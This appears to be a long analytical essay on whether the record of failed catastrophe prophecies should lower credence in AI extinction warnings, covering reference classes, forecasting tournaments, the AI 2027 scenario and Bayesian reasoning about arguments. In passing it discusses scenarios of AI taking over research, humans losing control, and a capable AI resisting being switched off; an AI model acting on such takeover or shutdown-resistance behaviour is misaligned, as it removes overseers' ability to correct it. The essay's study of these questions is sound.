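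People feared nuclear weapons for three successive reasons. At first, the explosions seemed enough to end civilisation. In 1950 Szilard drew attention to cobalt bombs, whose fallout would stay lethal for years. Nobody built one, and Landau-Taylor says the weather would have spread the fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. In the 1980s scientists proposed the theory of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cause a famine. Landau-Taylor cites two pieces of evidence against it: the oil fires of the 1991 Gulf War did not send smoke as high as predicted, and Canadian wildfire smoke cleared from the stratosphere in 2017 faster than the models implied.

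The other four fears stem from ordinary industry: overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials, pollution and global warming. Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* spread the fear of overpopulation, and *The Limits to Growth* spread the fears about raw materials and pollution. Ehrlich also later helped to organise the campaign about nuclear winter.

Landau-Taylor thinks all these beliefs spread in much the same way. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound given its assumptions. Some of them then publish a vivid account of how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they still state openly. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, though nobody has settled the argument.

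Landau-Taylor's pattern is a good reason not to treat the popularity of a fear as evidence for it. It is a weaker reason to reject what the intellectuals originally said, because it describes how an idea spreads after someone has had it. The eight dangers also have little in common. Poison gas and food shortages, for example, work in different ways, so the class does badly on Yudkowsky's test even without AI in it.

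Landau-Taylor largely accepts this. He writes that people should evaluate each prediction's reasoning apart from the trend, and that technology has become more destructive since 1918. He objects to the step from claiming that a catastrophe is possible to claiming that it is near. He thinks AI warners take that step using graphs and surveys that cannot support it. If he is right, the warnings are weak because of this specific flaw, and the eight earlier cases are useful mainly for showing readers where to look for it.

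### How scoring changes the rate

None of the eight fears has fully come true, so the simplest score is 0 out of 8, which gives the next one a 10% chance under Laplace's rule. That score depends on how one counts disasters that people prevented, and the Y2K bug is the standard example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900. Programmers worked on the problem for over a decade, governments spent billions, and a United Nations centre tracked each country's readiness. The new year passed with little trouble, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

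The Y2K warning that unrepaired programs would fail was correct, and engineers could test it by setting a computer's clock to the last second of 1999 and watching what happened. Sceptics point out that countries which spent little on repairs also had few problems, but these countries often depended less on computers, and much of their software came from Western firms that had already fixed it. A single entry for "Y2K" in a list of failures groups this correct warning with the false prediction that planes would fall from the sky on the night.

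Pollution is a similar case. Landau-Taylor lists it as an apocalypse that never arrived, but he also explains that most wealthy countries made industry clean up during the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. By his own account, the problem shrank because people acted on it. If every such case counts as a false alarm, warners lose credibility whenever people heed them and prevent the harm. But if every disaster that doesn't happen counts as a success, warners get credit even when there was no danger. Fair scoring requires evidence of what would have happened without the response, such as the clock tests provided for Y2K.

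Some warnings are conditional. Szilard's warning about cobalt bombs and the warnings about nuclear winter described what would follow a nuclear war, so the absence of such a war doesn't show whether they were right. Smoke from burning oil wells and forests, however, is evidence about nuclear winter.

Baldwin wrongly predicted the end of civilisation, but he was right that bombers would devastate cities in a war that became the deadliest in history. Warnings with deadlines are also hard to score. Someone who warned in 1920 of a ruinous European war within ten years would have been wrong, but it would have been a mistake to stop worrying about war in 1931 because that prediction had failed.

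Warnings without a date never fail, so lists of failed prophecies leave them out. Landau-Taylor observes that the most careful writers describe only possible scenarios, and that nobody can prove them wrong when nothing happens. They deserve no credit for that, but their absence means the lists overrepresent people rash enough to name a year, and may make warners as a group look less reliable than they are.

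These choices can change the result severalfold. Suppose a scorer drops the three nuclear fears because no nuclear war has tested them, pollution because governments acted, and global warming because the outcome is still open. Three failures remain, and Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that the next warning will come true. If the scorer counts one of those three as a success because of the Second World War, the record becomes one in three and the estimate rises to 40%. That change is fair if the question is how often such warnings precede a mass disaster, but not if it is how often they precede extinction, which the war came nowhere near causing. There are too few cases for any of these figures to be an estimate of the danger from AI.

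The direction of past errors also matters. In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Howard argues that AI warnings deserve little trust because people have a "wretched" record of predicting technology. The main example is a 1937 report for President Roosevelt that failed to foresee nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics and computers. That report underestimated technology, so its mistakes can't show that today's warners overestimate it. Howard also underestimated technology by predicting that AI would remain confined to specialised tasks, which general-purpose systems have since disproved.

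### Whether AI extinction has a reference class at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction through AI is too unlike anything in the past for anyone to estimate its probability from precedents. They describe a spectrum of how well precedents work for different events. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future ones, while an estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen. Political events are harder because they can be classified in several ways. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

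Extinction through AI lies further along the same spectrum. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that kill many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it. They add that asteroids are an exception among threats to humanity, because people can use thousands of small impacts and well-understood physics to work out how often large ones occur.

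Estimates based on precedents support this view. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried many classes and ways of combining them. The resulting chances of human extinction from AGI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. Asking experts and forecasters directly does not narrow the range much. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best of its kind, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%, and months of debate changed few minds.

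Narayanan and Kapoor aim their argument at people who give high probabilities, but it also counts against people who infer a low probability from failed prophecies. If animal extinctions are too unlike AI to be informative, the famine that Ehrlich predicted is hardly a better guide. Someone who discounts AI warnings might reply that the relevant class is warnings, which are plentiful, rather than extinctions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this with the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That record doesn't support the claim, because skill at predicting elections does not carry over to aliens. By the same reasoning, Ehrlich's lack of skill at predicting famine does not carry over to Hubinger.

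The two authors defend treating the sides differently. They argue that the burden of justifying an estimate falls on advocates of high estimates, because those advocates want governments to restrict what people may do. That is a reasonable principle for governments, and it could hold even if nobody knew the size of the risk, but it is no reason to think the risk is small. One reader of the essay objected that uncertainty also applies to the authors' own claim, made with some confidence, that restricting AI development is likely to increase the danger.

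Their later "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) relies on a reference class of its own. According to Thompson (2026) in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, it places AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet. This need not contradict their earlier essay, because a reference class can be good enough for predicting how fast businesses adopt a technology and useless for predicting extinction. Critics still reject the comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology* denies that AI is merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that progress has strict speed limits and that control would be enough without alignment.

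The comparison is very weak evidence about extinction if it only counts cases, since three technologies that did not kill everyone would leave a 20% chance that a fourth will under Laplace's rule. It can support a much lower figure only if AI shares the features that made electricity controllable, and judging that requires studying how AI systems behave.

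## The forecasting record of those who now warn about AI

A listener who cannot find a good class of past warnings for comparison can instead look at how well the people now warning about AI have forecast it so far. A speaker's own past forecasts are more direct evidence than other people's failures, because they reflect the same habits of thought, and often the same sources, as the current warning.

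### Combining a personal record with a group average

Personal forecasting records are useful only if some people forecast better than others, and some do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a forecasting tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The researchers tracked each person's accuracy and identified individuals who did substantially better than the baselines.

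A short record can still mislead, because a few correct forecasts may be luck. Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which moves an individual's result towards the group average, and moves it further when the record is short.

Suppose the caretaker's tenants are right about gas leaks 2% of the time, but one tenant has been right in two of her four calls, or 50%. The caretaker decides to give the group average the weight of 20 calls, which at 2% would include 0.4 leaks. He then estimates the chance that her next call is right as (0.4 + 2)/(20 + 4), or 10%. If she had been right in 20 of 40 calls, his estimate would be (0.4 + 20)/(20 + 40), or 34%. For a tenant with three false alarms and no leaks, it would be 1.7%, slightly below the 2% for a tenant with no record. The group average should get more weight when tenants are similarly reliable and less when their reliability varies widely.

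People who warn about AI have a record of forecasting its progress, and some have raised alarms about particular systems, but nobody has a personal record of predicting human extinction.

### A search for false alarms

In December 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. One advocate who doubted this asked on X for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had proved false. The advocate found none in the replies, or in five published accusations of crying wolf, including Roose's.

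This was a weak test because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the advocate's followers shared the worry about AI. Still, critics who knew of an example had a good reason to answer. Some accusations were also premature, including one against Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2023 he expected AI smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast cannot fail before 2043.

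The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many more failed forecasts, most of which predicted that AI would become capable sooner than it did. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years. Yudkowsky guessed in 2001 that self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, and Hinton said in 2016 that AI would outdo radiologists within five years. The closest to a failed prophecy of doom is from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards.

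These errors are a reason to distrust the dates Yudkowsky and Hinton forecast. They do not show how often either man is wrong, because the archive leaves out forecasts that came true.

The replies on X mostly cited decisions and proposals, which people should judge differently from predictions. A car journey without a crash disproves a prediction that there would be one, but it doesn't show that wearing a seat belt was a mistake. Someone who proposes a seat belt law may be wrong about the danger, the law's drawbacks or both, but a single safe journey isn't enough evidence to tell.

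### Withholding GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the company's fears: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts and spam. The company did not mention catastrophe. It called withholding the full model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

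OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and the full model nine months later. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although partner researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

OpenAI withheld the model as a precaution because it predicted that people might misuse it. The misuse did not appear in those nine months, but the delay did little to prevent it, since MIT Technology Review reported that other researchers had built copies. Still, OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible, and waiting had few downsides.

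People who worked on GPT-2 disagree about what the episode showed. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI suggested that year that its concerns had been overblown, and Miles Brundage, its former policy lead, accused the company of rewriting its history. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the announcement, thinks a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

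Critics revived the comparison in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out that Anthropic had stronger evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, because the model had found thousands of security flaws in operating systems and browsers. When Anthropic later made Mythos generally available with safeguards, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company had "played the media like a fiddle". The release does not show that the model was safe without safeguards, though it is fair to ask how well they work.

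### Compute thresholds and the pause letter

In 2023 several groups proposed rules for models trained with more than a given amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Future Society, a non-profit, said models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP could pose an existential risk if they were seriously misaligned. It wanted developers of such models to accept outside audits and to withdraw any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta's Llama 2-70B, released the summer before the proposal appeared, was above the lower limit.

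The audits were a policy proposal, but the statement about existential risk was a factual claim, and at the lower limit it now looks wrong. The advocate who searched for false alarms called the low limit a mistake but not a failed prediction, which seems slightly generous. One reply on X alleged that StopAI, a protest group, went further and claimed that every model above 10²³ FLOP risked sudden extinction, then later deleted the claim from its website. The advocate could not confirm this, but if it is true, it is the clearest false alarm the advocate found.

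In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories carried on and no catastrophe followed, but the letter had not given a date for one or claimed that existing systems put people in immediate danger. It was a policy proposal, and critics can reasonably argue that a pause would have done more harm than good.

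The safe release of stronger models is weak evidence against the risk. Suppose a signatory thought the next generation of models had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. She would have given a safe release a 95% chance, and someone who saw no danger would have given it 100%. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, so a safe release should lower our confidence in her view only slightly.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, unlike the letter, was a forecast. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They wrote one ending in which humanity loses control and a more hopeful one. They said their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario was not a recommendation.

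In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were later. Many readers had assumed that they were confident about 2027. A median is the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, can still expect the event to come later.

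AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that when the *AI 2027* scenario came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. Several newspapers compared the old mode, 2027, with a new median, which exaggerated the shift. However, *AI 2027* had put that year in its title and had not reported the medians very prominently.

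Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on a test of software repair was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%, while OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They counted the section on China as a miss because the government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described.

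In November 2026 they found that they had erred in the other direction. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now think it likely that, unless people deliberately slow development, a company will in 2027 have AI researchers so good that it would rather lose its human researchers than the AI ones. METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the forecasters' error may be smaller than it appears.

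*AI 2027* therefore can't yet be a failed prophecy, and its authors' dates have been both too early and too late. Their call for a pause, in the same November post, is a policy proposal that readers should judge separately from the forecast.

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster also rests on a scenario he posted in August 2021. His co-authors say that it got many things wrong, but that he foresaw models that reason in written steps, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. This is real evidence of skill, but people remember the scenario because it turned out well. With so many people forecasting AI, a few will do well by chance, so estimates of his skill should be adjusted somewhat toward the average forecaster's.

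Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, has a shorter record. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rates three of its major predictions as on track and four as undecided. One prediction, that openly available models would fade, was clearly wrong.

### The tournament's first results

A few well-known forecasters are a small sample, and people choose them partly because of how their forecasts turned out. A better test fixes the questions and participants in advance, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in the 2022 tournament where AI experts and specialist forecasters disagreed about extinction. The 169 participants included experts in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", who had excellent records on earlier questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

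The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
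| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The forecasters greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

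Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. This weakens Recht's complaint about forecasters who extend curves, but only somewhat, because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

The institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. The tournament results so far do not support the idea that people worried about extinction are either poor forecasters or unusually good ones.

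Taken alone, the four AI results arguably favour the worried side, but they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Experts gave the actual outcomes on these questions about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were also more pessimistic about AI.

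Other surveys also found underestimates, though not on every test. In forecasts that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected from 2021 to 2023, both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. The experts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating it, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. For 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was almost exact on very hard mathematics (40% against an actual 40.7%) but too low on a hacking test (62% against 82%). Lifland and Kokotajlo note that forecasters that year overestimated performance on software repair, predicting 88% when the best score was 81%.

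### Predictions that AI would stall

People who expected AI to stall were right for decades. Anyone who doubted Simon in 1965 was right, as was anyone who doubted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, when he predicted in 1970 that a machine would have average human intelligence within eight years.

Since about 2020 their record has been poor. In March 2022 Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and AI reached Olympiad gold a little over three years later. He was right that such systems would remain unreliable, but wrong that progress was about to stop. The recent record should count for more, because recent systems work much more like today's than Minsky's did.

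Lifland's forecasts show how discounting a group can go wrong. In 2021 he assumed that people in AI and AI safety were biased towards early dates, and his median for AGI was 2060. In July 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, and moved his median to 2050. By April 2025 it was 2031. He may have been right that insiders were biased, and Simon and Minsky had given him reason to suspect it, but his suspicion led him to expect slower progress than occurred.

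People who correctly predicted fast AI progress could still be wrong about extinction, because AI could improve quickly and stay under control. But many people dismiss the danger because they expect AI to stall, and the recent record gives little support for that expectation.

### Warnings without a date

Critics complain that some warnings can never be proven wrong because they have no date. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to say when he expects a catastrophe. He thinks AI could improve itself and overpower humanity at almost any point, so another year without a catastrophe doesn't refute his view.

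A warning without a date can still be tested. If a geologist says that a fault will someday cause a large earthquake, others can check the claim by measuring the strain in the rock. Warnings about AI could be tested in a similar way if both sides agreed on early signs. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, with one group putting it at 20% and the other at 0.12%. They looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would most change their minds. Such questions are hard to find. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes feedback in this area as slow and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes as "elusive".

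A warning can also depend on an event instead of a date, as those about nuclear winter did. One person who replied to the search for false alarms put the chance of doom at about 90% if superintelligence arrives. If it arrives and people survive well past the danger, that would favour a 10% estimate of the risk over this one by 9 to 1, because survival had a 90% chance on the lower estimate and a 10% chance on the higher. Before superintelligence arrives, a year without disaster tests neither this claim nor a sceptic's assurance that superintelligence would be harmless.

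Some people who warn about AI have now given dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The advocate who searched for false alarms wrote in early 2025 that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf.

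Yet the same advocate suggested making fewer and less specific forecasts, so that critics would have less to attack. This would protect the warners' reputations but deprive listeners of the evidence they need to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Kokotajlo and colleagues instead published concrete predictions so that people could later evaluate who was right. By the end of 2027, for example, anyone will be able to check whether AI companies still want their human researchers.

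## Whether examining the argument makes the record of past warners irrelevant

A listener can now read and judge the argument of the people who warn about AI, without waiting until the end of 2027 to see whether they were right. Once she has done so, it may seem pointless to bring up Ehrlich, since she has better evidence than other people's mistakes.

### Screening off

In probability theory, one piece of evidence can make another redundant. Evidence E screens off a fact R from a claim H when

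P(H given E and R) = P(H given E)

so that someone who already knows E learns nothing more about H from R. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. A person who knows only that it is night should give a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and should still say 90% on learning that it is night.

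Yudkowsky argues that a good argument screens off a speaker's authority in the same way. In his example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks, and a listener gives the geologist's statement a 90% chance of being true and the teenager's 10%. Both then present full technical cases that are equally good, and the listener finds that the references check out. The listener should now think the geologist's statement is at most slightly more likely to be true than the teenager's. An expert's opinion is evidence because experts tend to notice good arguments for true claims, so someone who has the arguments hardly needs the opinion.

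This works only if the listener knows enough to follow the argument and the speaker has disclosed everything that led to the belief. Even then, Yudkowsky gives authority a little weight, because experienced people are more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument omits, and judging a single step can take intuitions built up over thirty years. He also thinks that some subjects, such as global warming, involve so many observations that people who check the evidence themselves will do worse than people who decide which authority to trust.

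AI warnings often don't meet these conditions. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is a personal judgement, and a reader cannot inspect everything behind it. Coxon's report of what his colleagues believe is testimony, so his honesty still matters. But when a warner has explained in full why a capable AI would resist being switched off, for example, a reader who can follow the reasoning has little reason to care whether the warner resembles Ehrlich.

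### What the base rate still does

The record of failed warnings suggests both that people who issue warnings are often careless and that civilisation is hard to destroy. A reader who has checked an argument for carelessness no longer needs the record to judge how careful its author was. But the evidence that civilisation is hard to destroy still bears on whether the conclusion is true.

The caretaker who gets calls about gas is in the same position. Once he is checking the cellar with his meter, it no longer matters whether the caller is a nervous person. But it still matters that leaks are rare in his building, because the meter sometimes gives a false alarm.

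Suppose that out of 1,000 warnings, 10 are true and rest on sound arguments, while 990 are false and rest on unsound ones. A careful reader examines them all and accepts 80% of the sound arguments and 10% of the unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 8. She therefore accepts 8 sound arguments and 99 unsound ones, so an argument she accepts has an 8 in 107 chance of being sound, or about 7.5%. If 100 of the 1,000 warnings had been true, she would have accepted 80 sound arguments and 90 unsound ones, and the chance would be 47%.

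Her scrutiny was equally good both times, so the base rate alone explains why she should think one claim unlikely and give the other a nearly even chance. The table shows how her final credence depends on the base rate and on how often unsound arguments pass her scrutiny, assuming that sound ones pass 80% of the time.

| Unsound arguments that survive | Likelihood ratio | Credence from a 1% base rate | Credence from a 10% base rate |
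|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 10% | 8 | 7.5% | 47% |
| 1% | 80 | 45% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | 98.8% | 99.9% |

The base rate almost stops mattering only in the bottom row. A computer-checked proof meets that row's standard, so nobody needs to ask how many earlier attempts to prove the theorem failed. Arguments about how future AI systems will behave fall far short of it.

Reading the argument can also lower the reader's credence. With a 1% base rate and the original survival rates, she rejects 2 sound arguments and 891 unsound ones, so a claim whose argument she rejects has a 0.2% chance of being true. A sceptic who finds a serious flaw in the case for AI risk is therefore entitled to be more confident than one who relies on the record alone.

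The record also affects which row of the table applies. *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth* convinced many readers, and Landau-Taylor thinks the reasoning behind the eight earlier fears was usually sound given its assumptions. If unsound arguments for catastrophe get past careful readers 40% of the time, surviving scrutiny raises the credence only from 1% to 2%. Past failures are therefore a reason for the reader to trust both the warners' judgement and her own less.

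She can set the base rate aside if she examines why it is low. Forecasts of resource collapse seem to have failed because high prices brought new supplies and substitutes. If she can establish that nothing comparable would correct a dangerous AI system in time, those failures are little evidence about AI. She therefore has to understand why the earlier warnings failed, in addition to finding no flaw in the warner's argument.

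### When an argument may contain a hidden flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for allowing for errors that nobody has spotted. An expert who calculates the chance of a catastrophe is really giving the chance on the assumption that the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the overall probability is

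P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Their example is a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

Such flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe a safety analysis of about 30 steps for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the analysis ignored observation selection effects.

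When an estimate is very high, the correction lowers it. Suppose an argument concludes that superintelligence would have a 95% chance of killing everyone, and a reader gives the argument a 30% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, she returns to what she would have believed without it, say 1%. Her overall estimate should then be about 29%. The record of past warners still matters because it helps to set that 1%.

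Sceptics have to make the same allowance, since their argument from failed prophecies may also be flawed. Suppose a sceptic infers from the record that the risk is 1 in 10,000, but admits a 10% chance that AI differs from earlier dangers in a way that invalidates the comparison. If he would put the risk at 10% in that case, his overall estimate should be about 1%, a hundred times his original figure.

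Ord and colleagues recommend seeking independent arguments for the same conclusion, and dividing assessors into a blue team that tries to measure the risk objectively and a red team that tries to demonstrate it. If two readers, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, independently passed an argument, the credence would rise from 1% to 39%. Their agreement should count for less if they learned the subject from the same books, because they would probably miss the same mistakes.

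### Hearing only selected arguments

The calculations so far assume that the reader came across each argument by chance, but speakers choose the versions that persuade. Suppose an author tries ten versions of an unsound argument and publishes one that readers cannot fault. If each version has an independent 10% chance of surviving scrutiny, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. At least one version of a sound argument would almost certainly survive too, so the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 1.5, and the reader's probability that the argument is sound should rise only from 1% to 1.5%. Sceptics also publish their best replies, and a reader should discount those for the same reason.

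An evening of argument can change people's estimates of AI risk considerably. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an event that lasted about an hour. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, a view long associated with the non-profit. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments.

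Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The people who had known little also gained the most confidence in their answers.

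The argument may be strong and unfamiliar to newcomers, or it may have weaknesses that only experienced listeners notice. These results fit both explanations equally well, and ten experts are too few to decide between them. The people in the audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title.

### When people should not trust their own judgement

The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters. The theory seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories contradicted each other but all seemed practically proven. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe.

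Alexander points out that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, a listener should ignore how convincing they sound and keep his prior. In the table's terms, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a credence of 1% stays at 1%. He thinks this is the right policy for most people most of the time, but he uses it only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He concedes that people who never learn to dismiss arguments this way are the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

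His experience suggests a test for readers of AI warnings, which is to read the strongest case for catastrophe and then the strongest case against it. If each convinces a reader completely while she is reading it, she cannot tell good arguments from bad ones on this subject. Alexander later co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he evidently does not think everyone should ignore arguments about AI.

A person who cannot judge the arguments can still defer to experts. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, argues that ordinary people should usually do this on controversial public questions. If the experts agree, a layperson who works through the evidence will either reach the same conclusion and gain nothing, or reach a different one and probably be wrong. If the experts disagree, the question is evidently too hard for them and so probably too hard for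 the layperson, who should suspend judgement.

Huemer argues that when laypeople combine their own assessment with the experts', theirs should count for very little beside so many others, and that people are tempted to give their own views too much weight. For those who still trust individual reasoning, he gives the example of a sincere undergraduate who has passed a course in critical thinking and who, after careful study, announces that moral statements are neither true nor false. Few people would believe this merely because the student had concluded it. Huemer asks why careful thinking by an average student should be good enough to convince the student if it is not good enough to convince others.

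Experts disagree about AI extinction, so he would advise laypeople to suspend judgement. This does not support the dismissive view, because someone who suspends judgement has not concluded that the warnings are false. Deferring to the experts' estimates would not support it either. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares cite, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16%.

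Huemer allows an exception when the experts are more biased than ordinary people, or have not seriously tried to assess the arguments. The possibility that experts are biased is not enough, because ordinary people may be just as biased. Sceptics and warners can each point to possible bias on the other side, since some AI safety researchers owe their careers to the belief that AI is dangerous and many engineers owe theirs to building it.

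In *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, Vaidya objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability, and proposes instead that its value lies in forming a critical identity. That may be a good reason to teach critical thinking, but it does not help anyone estimate the risk from AI. A stronger objection is that deferring sensibly requires critical thinking. A layperson who wants to defer on AI extinction must first decide whether the relevant experts are machine-learning researchers, safety researchers or specialist forecasters, and these groups give very different answers.

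### What happens when people examine the arguments together

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week project with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, and the two sides still disagreed widely at the end. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

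The sceptics changed their estimates as if they had seen evidence with a Bayesian likelihood ratio of 1.2, which is very weak. Even that may exaggerate the effect of the arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

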